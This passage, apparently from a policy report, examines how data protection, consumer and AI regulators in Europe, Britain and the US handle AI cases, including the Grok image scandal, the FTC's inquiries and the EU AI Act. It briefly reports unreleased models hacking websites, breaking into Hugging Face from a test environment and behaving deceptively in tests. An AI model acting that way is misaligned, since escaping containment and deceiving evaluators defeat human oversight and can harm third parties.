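Under the GDPR's rules on mutual assistance, one authority can also ask another for information or ask it to carry out an inspection. In a joint operation, staff from several authorities investigate together. The host authority can give visiting officials some of its own powers, and its country is liable for any damage they cause.

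Authorities use some of these tools far more than others. The European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR, as reported by PPC Land, counted about 12,300 informal requests for assistance, almost 1,000 formal ones and only five joint operations, which involved authorities from seven member states. Authorities attributed the low number of joint operations to differences between national procedures and uncertainty about how such operations should work, although the EDPB had issued guidelines on the subject in 2021.

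Regulators understandably prefer informal requests. An official can answer an email in an afternoon, whereas a joint operation needs agreement on whose law applies, who pays, who signs and which language to use. For most cases an email is enough. Lead authorities had issued around 1,500 draft decisions, according to the same review, and 990 of these had led to final decisions that found an infringement. The system does produce results, but very few against the developers of frontier AI.

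In July 2026 the heads of the data protection authorities met in Dublin and discussed how to pool their staff. The EDPB (2026) reported that authorities receiving complaints might provide resources to lead authorities, and that they would all hold workshops on enforcement procedures. Des Hogan, who chairs the DPC, wanted more joint operations. The EDPB also asked the European Commission to propose a law that would let the authorities exchange information, including confidential information, with regulators in other fields.

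Lending staff makes sense if the lender would otherwise investigate the same company. If 20 authorities each had one person working separately on a developer that Ireland's DPC oversees, they would produce 20 thin case files. If all 20 people went to the DPC, its staff of 295 would grow by about 7%, and the group could include a few people who understand how a model works. But the authorities that receive the most complaints about a company often have the longest backlogs. Austria's authority has lost most of its interns and puts complaints first, so it would have to lend someone who would otherwise be handling its own complaints.

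The proposals included no numbers, money or date. Authorities could start lending staff and running joint operations under the existing rules, but they have had that option since 2018. Sharing confidential information needs a new law, which the Commission would have to propose and the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve.

### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has already passed one law to speed up cross-border cases, the Procedural Regulation. It was signed on 26 November 2025 and published in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025, according to EUR-Lex's official record of its passage, *Procedure 2023/0202/COD COM (2023) 348*. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* confirms that it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies only from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025), which is why the EDPB still called it "upcoming"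 at the Dublin meeting. PPC Land mistakenly described it as still under negotiation in July 2026.

The full text is the European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). A complaint about a chatbot lodged in Vienna on 1 June 2027 would have to move at roughly this pace:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Austria sends the complaint to Ireland | 6 weeks | 13 July 2027 |
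| Ireland confirms that it is the lead authority | 6 weeks | 24 August 2027 |
| Ireland sends out a summary of the key issues | 3 months from confirmation | 24 November 2027 |
| Ireland sends out a draft decision | 15 months from confirmation | 24 November 2028 |
| Other authorities may object | 4 weeks | 22 December 2028 |
| Ireland adopts the decision | 1 month | 22 January 2029 |

The complainant would have a decision after almost 20 months. In a complex case, the lead authority can extend its 15-month deadline once, by up to 12 months, and objections from other authorities would add more time. Italy's Garante took 19 months to go from its emergency order to its fine against OpenAI, which the Rome court annulled, so even the standard timetable would be no faster. It would still be much faster than the handling of the Polish complaint.

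Simple cases follow a procedure with a shorter time limit of 12 months and fewer formalities. Most complaints about frontier AI probably won't qualify, because the procedure is not meant for cases that raise general legal questions or affect large numbers of people in several countries.

Missing a deadline does not make a decision invalid, so a developer can't escape a fine by showing that the lead authority was late. But a complainant can use the delay, because a court deciding whether an authority has failed to handle a complaint must consider whether the authority kept to the time limits. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, any authority that had warned it of an urgent need to act can impose a temporary measure in its own country without having to prove the urgency again.

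This gives small authorities some leverage over a slow lead authority. It also gives the lead authority another reason to put complaints ahead of investigations it chose itself, because only complainants can go to court over a missed deadline.

The regulation also contains an early-resolution route, which either the authority that received the complaint or the lead authority can use. It covers complaints about people's individual rights, such as access, correction and erasure. The steps are short:

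1. The authority contacts the company and obtains evidence that the infringement has ended.
2. It tells the complainant that the complaint no longer has a purpose.
3. The complainant has four weeks to object. An objection blocks early resolution.
4. If there is no objection and the case is still with the authority that received it, that authority closes it within two weeks. A lead authority instead has four weeks to send the others a short draft decision.

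Many ordinary complaints, such as one about an ignored request for a personal file, could end this way without leaving Vienna, which would help both offices. Complaints about a chatbot's false statements fit less well. ChatGPT stopped calling the Norwegian man a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people, but noyb argued that the false claim might still be in the model. One could argue that the infringement has ended, or that only its most visible effect has. A complaint that relies only on the duty to keep data accurate may also not qualify, because that duty is a general principle of the GDPR and does not appear in its chapter on individual rights.

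After a complaint is resolved early, the lead authority can still investigate the same subject, for instance because the problem is systemic, but an office with a long queue may not do so. The new cooperation rules apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after their start date, so they won't help any of the three ChatGPT complainants.

### Grok's training data

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into the social network X. It has drawn attention from more regulators than any other chatbot. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has dealt with it repeatedly because X's European company is in Dublin.

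In the summer of 2024, X was training Grok on the public posts of European users who had not changed a setting to opt out. After talks failed to stop this, the DPC applied in August to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask a judge to suspend processing when people's rights need urgent protection. X agreed within days to stop using the posts while the case was before the court, and in September it made the promise permanent. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

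The action took about a month and protected users in all 30 countries, which no smaller authority could have achieved alone. But X's promise covered only posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and the court never ruled on whether X could lawfully train on public posts. That August, noyb complained to authorities in nine countries to get an answer to that question.

On 11 April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into it. Unlike the court action, an inquiry can end in a fine and settle the legal question for other developers. But an authority that completes only a few large inquiries a year can't settle many questions this way.

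In November 2026 the DPC objected to another source of training data. X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered information about people other than its users, and X had trained models on it. The DPC asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Gerke's headline, *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*, makes the request sound like an order by describing the Irish regulator as "stopping" the training. X may have complied so readily because the DPC had shown in 2024 that it was prepared to go to court.

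### The sexualised images

At the end of 2025, X users discovered that they could have Grok undress real people in photos they posted. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people affected, and the photos were often ordinary ones from the internet. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample, so it could be too high or too low.

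Regulators reacted to Grok much faster than they had reacted to ChatGPT. On 7 January 2026 the ICO confirmed that it had asked X and xAI for urgent information. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok a few days later. Four regulators in Britain and the EU opened formal investigations between 12 January and 17 February.

| Regulator | Opened in 2026 | Law | Main question | Highest possible fine |
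|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | 12 January | Online Safety Act | Did X protect British users from illegal images? | £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| ICO | 3 February | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act | Did X and xAI use people's data lawfully and build in safeguards? | £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover |
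| DPC | 17 February | GDPR | Did X use the data of people in the EU lawfully and build in safeguards? | €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover |

Where the table gives two limits, the higher one applies. French police also searched X's offices in Paris on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation. Italy's Garante had warned people who use such tools that they could be breaking the law themselves.

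The regulators' different powers affect the result. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in Britain in the most serious cases. But it could not investigate images that people made with the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. The ICO (2026) did not face this limit, since it can investigate any company whose processing of personal data falls under British law, and it named both X's Irish company and xAI. It can order either company to hand over information or change how it processes data. The two regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a standing group of British regulators.

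The most important change came early. On 9 January X allowed only paying subscribers to generate images in its replies, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then only Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, on 12 January. The ICO's questions, the two Asian bans, the threat of more investigations and a lot of bad publicity all came in the same fortnight, so it is impossible to say which persuaded X.

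Formal results have taken much longer. In early December 2026, more than ten months after the European Commission opened its case, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome. She thinks the case should be easy. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had published three assessments, and none covered Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. According to internal documents she cites, two or three people worked on Grok's safety for most of 2025.

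Vergnolle fears that if the Commission can't get results where the content is so plainly illegal, it will do worse on disputed subjects such as disinformation. She also doubts whether the EU needed a new ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect the week she was writing, when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. A specific ban does help an understaffed regulator, because proving that an app undresses people takes far less work than proving that a large company assessed its risks badly. But X's failure to mention Grok at all was easy to spot, so a lack of clear rules can't fully explain the delay.

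### Did parallel cases save effort?

The ChatGPT investigations of 2023 mostly duplicated one another. Authorities in Italy, Spain, France, Poland and several German states questioned the same company about the same product under the same law. France's CNIL had at least five complaints. A shared questionnaire saved some drafting, but every office still had to read the answers and form a view. The investigations produced one decision, which a court annulled.

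The EU would have been worse off if national authorities had all waited for a lead authority, because there was none until February 2024. Italy's emergency order got ChatGPT's users a privacy notice and a way to object in the spring of 2023. Several authorities then duplicated work by trying to finish the same case. They could have agreed that one would continue it and the others would send their findings.

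With Grok's images, the EU's data protection authorities avoided most of this duplication because they could leave the inquiry to the DPC. One inquiry takes far less work than 30. But people in all 30 countries then depend on the DPC's staff and judgement, and a weak decision would apply in all of them unless another authority had time to read the draft and object.

In the four investigations in the table, however, each regulator applies its own law, and none could simply take over from the others. But all four need to know how the image tool worked, what safeguards it had and what X knew. Suppose that each investigation takes 5,000 hours, including 2,000 to establish these common facts. Working separately, the four regulators would spend 20,000 hours. If one of them established the facts for all four, the total would fall to 14,000. If coordination then took each regulator 500 hours, the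 total would be 16,000, a fifth less than working separately. If the common facts took each regulator less than about 670 hours to establish alone, coordination would take more time than it saved.

The EU's regulators can't count on that saving yet. In Dublin, the EDPB asked for a clear legal basis for sharing confidential information, and the regulators still lack one. If they do share, the other three will repeat any mistake the first regulator makes about how the tool works, and X could object that it gave its documents to one regulator for one purpose.

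A small authority can still help the DPC with a case like Grok's by testing the chatbot in its local language, which the DPC would struggle to do itself. A chatbot's safeguards may work in English but fail in Estonian or Slovene. An Estonian official could test the safeguards in Estonian in an afternoon and send the results to the DPC without opening a case.

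## Regulators outside data protection

Data protection authorities spend much of their time on complaints that the law requires them to handle. If that duty were the main thing keeping them from frontier AI, we would expect regulators without it to take up more AI cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is a good test because anyone can report a company to it, but it does not have to respond.

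### Nine million reports and 49 cases

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* counts more than 9.2 million new reports of fraud, identity theft, other financial trouble and unwanted phone calls in the agency's main consumer database in the 2025 fiscal year. That year the FTC filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal courts and nine in its own administrative process, or one for about every 188,000 reports. An EU authority that treated complaints from the public this way would soon be sued. The FTC uses the reports as leads and shares them with nearly 2,400 law enforcement users around the world.

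The FTC has limited staff. It asked for 1,183 full-time posts for 2027, including 583 for consumer protection. Britain's ICO has almost as many staff in total, for a population about a fifth the size. The FTC also has duties under more than 80 laws. Congress gave it $383.6 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about 10% less than the year before, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green puts its approved staff at 1,100.

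The FTC does not have to resolve individual complaints, but it has still brought few cases against frontier developers. The AI cases it highlights for 2025 are against much smaller companies that made false claims about AI. Workado advertised a tool that could tell AI text from human text with 98% accuracy, but independent tests put its accuracy at 53%. Ascend Ecom promised that its AI tools would earn customers thousands of dollars a month from online shops. These are sensible cases for a busy office, because a fairly simple test can show that a detector doesn't work, while it is much harder to show that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users makes some of them ill.

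The law also limits what the FTC can win by suing a large developer. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC cannot use its usual route to court to recover money for consumers when a company has broken only the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) repeats its request that Congress restore this power. More specific laws do allow penalties, and Disney agreed to pay $10 million under the children's privacy law. But a company that misled adults about its chatbot's safety might face only an order to stop.

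### The FTC's demands for information

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the demand covered how OpenAI trained its models, assessed their risks and described them to the public. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, or misled people about the risk of harm, including reputational harm. Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*, highlighted the collection of public data and the publication of false information. Italy's Garante had raised both issues three months earlier.

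More than three years later, no lawsuit or settlement from the FTC's inquiry had become public. The agency may have found nothing unlawful, run out of staff or lost interest when its leadership changed. It doesn't have to explain, because no complaint obliged it to investigate. By contrast, the Polish researcher whose complaint about ChatGPT has been pending since 2023 has a right to an answer.

The FTC returned to chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies with companion chatbots (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from users' attention, enforce age limits and handle personal information from conversations. The FTC voted three to none to issue the orders under section 6(b) of its founding act, which allows it to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. South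 Korea's preventive inspections also have the advantage of not requiring suspicion.

Such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. If the 2025 study of companion chatbots takes as long, users who were 15 when it began will be adults before it ends. But the 2025 orders may have had an effect sooner, because a company that must describe its safety tests to the FTC has a reason to run some.

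In its April 2026 testimony to the Senate, the FTC listed fraud, clear prices, subscriptions, event tickets, children's safety online and privacy among its consumer protection priorities. It did not list AI separately, though companion chatbots could come under children's safety. The FTC was also preparing for the Take It Down Act, a new law that since 19 May 2026 has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to their publication. It built a separate website for complaints about platforms that don't comply, and was still looking for specialist staff a month before the start date. The FTC does not have to resolve each complaint, but Congress will presumably notice if it ignores them.

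A faster and larger inquiry followed. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that they covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. The FTC was responding to a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the wider investigation to that summer.

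Publicity and politics probably explain this timing better than staff numbers do. The FTC had less money than in 2025, but the incidents were in the news and the White House wanted to look firm. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's new task force on superintelligence, and the budget request asks for the resources to "effectively pursue President Trump's agenda". In July 2026 the FTC had consulted on a policy statement about chatbots' alleged political bias, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). A regulator that doesn't have to answer complaints can choose such a subject whether or not many consumers have asked it to.

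### The states go to court

Each American state has an attorney general, who can sue companies under the state's consumer protection law. These officials have been much more willing than the FTC to sue chatbot companies.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI on 8 January 2026 for allegedly leading children to harm themselves, the first state lawsuit of its kind. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies, asking for stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. By May, the same outlet's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described a move from inquiries to enforcement.

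Pennsylvania brought a narrower case against Character.AI, relying on its rules about who may practise medicine (Michigan Public, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*, 2026). If the state can prove that a chatbot presented itself as a licensed doctor, it doesn't have to show how the model works or what harm it did to a particular patient. South Korea's regulator relied on a similarly simple question, whether OpenAI had missed a deadline, when it fined the company.

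In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight more states sued the company: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced paranoid thinking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had better protections for young people than many competitors and would keep adding to them.

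The eight states suing OpenAI chose their legal theory partly because it had just worked against Meta. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that consumer law bars a company from selling a dangerous product and lying about it, so the case depends largely on whether OpenAI told the truth. New Mexico won $942 million from Meta this way, more than twice the FTC's 2025 budget. In August 2026 Meta also settled with attorneys general from across the country. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) estimates that this agreement and a separate one with Texas could cost the company about $18 billion.

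With sums like these, a lawsuit can bring in many times what a state spends on staff to pursue it. A data protection authority usually gets no such return, since fines often go to the national treasury. The states can also reuse a tested argument instead of developing a new one. But the Meta cases began in 2023 and took about three years to settle, so even a suit built on a tested argument won't change ChatGPT quickly unless a judge orders changes early or OpenAI agrees to make them.

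Consumer law can also reach dangers that don't involve personal data. If a model helps someone write malware, for example, a consumer lawyer can ask whether the developer misled the public about that danger. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes claims of this kind by eight states, which want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they share human values. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general also wants a court to restrict OpenAI, by forbidding it from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors. A state judge may find it very hard to say what would satisfy such an order.

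Whether a state takes up an AI case can depend on the election calendar. Forty-two states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI, but only nine had sued by mid-October. Eight of those filed together, three weeks before the midterm elections, and seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general. Most American states elect their attorney general, which gives the officeholder an obvious reason to bring a popular lawsuit. An electoral motive doesn't weaken the allegations, and attorneys general may also sue because parents in their state are angry.

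Character.AI's bankruptcy shows another risk of waiting. The company had allowed children to talk to chatbots that posed as therapists and doctors, and several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in its bankruptcy case to protect users' conversations from a careless sale. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had 2.1 million American accounts whose holders said they were under 18. Character.AI had restricted children's access voluntarily, but the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could lift the restrictions. A binding order might have been harder to undo. Regulators that rely on a developer's promises, as Ireland's DPC often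 does, face the same problem if the developer is sold.

### Two British regulators

Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and, since the Online Safety Act of 2023, many online services. It has well over a thousand staff, several hundred of whom work on online safety. Companies pay for this work through fees, so Ofcom depends less on the Treasury than most complaints bodies do. Even so, more than 100,000 services may fall under the act, and Ofcom can examine only a small fraction closely. It doesn't rule on individual complaints about online content, but uses them to decide where to look.

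The wording of the Online Safety Act limits Ofcom's work on chatbots more than a lack of staff does. Parliament was already debating the bill when ChatGPT came out, and the act mainly covers services on which users can see each other's content, search engines, and pornography. A chatbot that talks to one person, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography falls outside it. This is why Ofcom could investigate Grok's images on X but not those from the separate Grok app. A companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating could therefore be outside Ofcom's powers, however many staff Ofcom had. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap for illegal content.

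Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law, which covers discrimination by any employer or service provider, whatever technology it uses. But the EHRC has very little money. Its 2024 budget was £17.1 million, the same as in 2016, and inflation had considerably reduced its value. It still made digital services and AI one of its six priorities for 2022 to 2025. It doesn't have to pursue every complaint of discrimination and can choose which people to support in court.

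Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission supported the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier who lost access to his account after problems with the app's facial recognition checks. He received a settlement in 2024. Backing a case like this costs far less than investigating a company, and every employer that uses similar software can take it as a warning.

For 2024/25 the EHRC concentrated on recruitment software, facial recognition by the police, bias in AI, and people who lack access to digital services. It did not separately target developers of frontier models. This makes legal sense because the clearest legal wrong occurs when somebody uses a biased model to turn down a job applicant. Asking one employer about one hiring tool is also easier than testing a general-purpose model for every form of discrimination. The EHRC's work on AI, like the ICO's priorities in 2022,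 was mostly about software that makes decisions about people.

### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt to create regulators specifically for AI. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software, and requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which most chatbots run on.

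The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities check whether most other AI systems comply with the act. The AI Office can also supervise a system built on its developer's own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

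Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the largest developers, test their models, order changes to them and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), although the AI Office as a whole is larger.

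The new regulator can demand documents, but that power is of limited use if it doesn't know which ones to ask for. An early case came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

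*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission then sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, asking about safety, security and copyright. That is roughly one company for each person in the evaluation unit. Eight think tanks want the Commission to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) predicts that until the team grows, enforcement will depend on complaints instead of systematic checks. The September letters suggest otherwise, since the Commission wrote to many companies at once without waiting for a complaint about each one. The harder test will be how many of the answers it follows up. By October the Commission was being criticised in Europe for the pace and staffing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

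Anyone can complain to the AI Office through an online tool, and whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model have their own channels. But the act gives complainants weaker rights than the GDPR does. The authorities must take complaints into account, but complainants have no equivalent of the right under Article 78 of the GDPR to sue after three months of silence. In this respect the AI Office is more like the FTC than the Austrian data protection authority.

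### Slow starts and later dates

The EU AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing that Yicai cites. The count is a rough measure of readiness and doesn't cover staffing. A country might have a working authority but notify the Commission late, or might name an office before hiring anyone for it. The act requires each government to give its authorities enough money and technical experts, but it provides no EU funds for them.

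Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in Denmark have had to make clear that they aren't human. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported four days later that Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor, so Danes had no Danish office where they could complain about breaches of this new right.

The Digital Omnibus gave governments more time for the hardest part of the work. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many high-risk rules were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table shows the main dates, including those given by Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, and AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

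| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbots must say that they are AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| AI output must carry a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material, or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
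| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside other products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers recruitment, credit, education and policing, as the National Law Review points out. It hardly affects frontier developers, whose models come under the Commission's powers.

### What data protection authorities got

Under the AI Act, member states must normally put data protection authorities, or an equally independent body, in charge of market surveillance for high-risk AI used by police, border officials and courts. Facial recognition is the best-known example. The Omnibus has postponed most of this work by 16 months, which helps authorities with a backlog of complaints.

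Governments can give their data protection authorities a larger role, but not all have. Italy chose its digital and cybersecurity agencies as the main AI authorities, even though the Garante, its data protection authority, had more experience with chatbots than any other regulator in Europe. The Garante keeps its powers under the GDPR, so an Italian chatbot company may have to deal with all three.

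The EDPS and the Dutch authority got extra money for AI and algorithms, but Austria's authority was facing a budget cut and would find even a modest new task difficult. If market surveillance needed three full-time people, it would take about 5% of the Austrian authority's 58 staff, and probably the few who understand the technology.

### Does a specialist regulator help?

Tracing some cases to the office that would handle them is the easiest way to see how much work the AI Office takes away from data protection authorities.

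| Case | Main authority |
|---|---|
| A new model can help people carry out cyberattacks | AI Office |
| A bank's chatbot, built on another company's model, doesn't say that it is AI | National market surveillance authority |
| The police use facial recognition on recorded video | Usually the data protection authority, from December 2027 |
| A chatbot invents a theft conviction for a teacher | Data protection authority |
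| An AI agent summarises an email from a man who never agreed to it | Data protection authority |
| A former employer sends a personnel file nine days late | Data protection authority |

The AI Office takes the cyberattack case, which data protection authorities could not have handled unless personal data was involved. The teacher, the man with the email and the warehouse worker still have to complain to a data protection authority, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place and has no general requirement that chatbots be accurate about people. A specialist regulator can therefore do valuable work without reducing the number of complaints a data protection authority has to handle.

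The AI Office could help more by sharing what it learns from testing models. A test may show what the training data contained or how often the model repeats personal details. A small authority could never afford such a test, but with the results it could decide the teacher's complaint much faster. Even an equality body might use them to look for discrimination. However, regulators in different fields still lack a clear legal basis for exchanging confidential information.

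A new AI regulator also gives older ones an excuse to wait. An official with 500 open complaints may reasonably think that the AI officials in Brussels should deal with ChatGPT. There is little evidence of this so far. Belgium's order against a chatbot app and the DPC's talks about private messages ended in November and December 2026, after the Commission's powers began. But both offices had probably started before then, and a decision not to open a case leaves no public trace. A fall in new AI cases from 2027, while complaints about AI keep rising, would suggest that authorities are waiting.

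Neither Britain nor the United States has a general AI regulator with powers like the AI Office's, but in both countries several existing bodies have investigated chatbots under older laws. Two American senators want a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. Such a board could study hacking by unreleased models with more expertise than the FTC or the attorney general of Iowa has. But it could also encourage both of them to leave chatbots to it, which would be a loss if the board had only 36 staff.

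The new bodies will also compete with the old ones for the few people who know both the law and the technology. The think tanks want the Commission to have 160 people, about 124 more than it had in August 2026. Hiring five technical experts for market surveillance in each of the 27 member states would add another 135 people. Some of the best candidates already work on AI at data protection authorities, so an office like Austria's could lose its only specialist to the new regulator that was meant to reduce its workload.

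## What is left undone, and the remedies proposed

If complaints and AI both take up more of an authority's time, it will probably do less of its other work. Binding orders, fines and investigations of data breaches are the most likely to be cut, because hardly anyone can go to court to demand them. Enforcement fell in several places, but AI explains less of the fall than one might expect.

### Three years of British enforcement

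Britain's figures are detailed enough to show when enforcement declined. The table's enforcement figures for the first two years come from Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, and those for 2025/26 come from Bishop and colleagues. The counts of complaints and breach reports come from the ICO and from Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*.

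| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 39,721 | 42,315 | 76,743 |
| Breach reports received | 11,680 | 12,412 | 17,431 |
| Breach reports that led to an investigation | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| UK GDPR fines | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Total of those fines | £13m | £3.8m | £32.4m |

In 2024/25 the ICO issued no UK GDPR enforcement notices, which are binding orders to stop or change something. It issued two the following year. Reprimands, which have no direct legal effect, fell from 31 to nine in 2024/25, and UK GDPR investigations fell from 285 to 43.

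The surge in complaints can't have caused this drop, because the surge came a year later. Complaints rose by only 6.5% in 2024/25, when investigations collapsed, and by 81% in 2025/26, when fines recovered. But the ICO often issues fines long after the events they punish. In March 2025, it fined a software company, Advanced, over a ransomware attack in 2022. Most of the eight fines in 2025/26 probably came from cases that staff had opened years before, so the lack of new investigations in 2024/25 may not reduce the number of fines until 2027 or 2028.

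The 3% of breach reports investigated in 2024/25 comes to about 370, yet Erdos counts only 43 UK GDPR investigations that year, so the ICO must use "investigation" in two senses. The fall from 3% to 2% may largely reflect the growing number of reports, since 2% of 17,431 reports is still about 350 investigations.

The backlog of breach reports is better evidence of displacement. The ICO received 40% more reports in 2025/26 but closed only 3.4% more. Open reports roughly quadrupled over the year, from 1,518 to about 6,300, because the ICO received 17,431 and closed only about 12,600. The complaints queue only doubled, because the ICO closed about 70% more complaints than the year before. One would expect this pattern if managers moved effort towards complainants, who can sue. However, some of the extra breach reports probably came from one large incident in summer 2025, and staff may have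 been able to deal with those together.

### Portugal, Spain and France

Portugal has the widest gap between investigations and penalties. PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025* (2026) reports that the country's authority, the CNPD, opened 2,037 investigations that year and began 88 penalty proceedings, but imposed only two fines, totalling €47,000. One was against a local government body and the other against a company that sent unwanted marketing messages.

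The CNPD issued only two fines, which it blames on a shortage of specialist staff and a paper-based procedure. Companies must file originals and duplicates of their documents, which staff then scan and send back. The law is also unclear about which court hears an appeal, so a case can expire while judges decide where it belongs. The authority had a record 36 staff and spent about €2.6 million of an initial budget of €3.7 million, so a lack of money alone does not explain the two fines. Nor does a sudden rise in work, because it had already opened 2,046 investigations the year before. It also issued 254 warnings and made 480 decisions on data breaches, most of them with security advice, so the number of fines understates what it did.

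Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has about as many inhabitants per member of staff as Portugal's, but fines far more often. Complaints to the AEPD rose 64% in 2025 to 30,931, and its fines passed €48 million, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD registered 30,931 complaints, 64% more* (2026). BDO's *AEPD 2025* notes that the agency resolved 29% more complaints than in 2024, but that the ratio of complaints resolved to complaints received fell from 96% to 76%. The AEPD attributes the fall to a lack of new posts for inspectors.

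Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches* describes how France's CNIL also had a record year for both complaints and fines in 2025. Fines therefore rose alongside complaints in Britain, Spain and France, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complaints simply leave regulators with less capacity for enforcement. However, a few very large fines can raise the total even as smaller cases disappear.

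### Fines that end up in court

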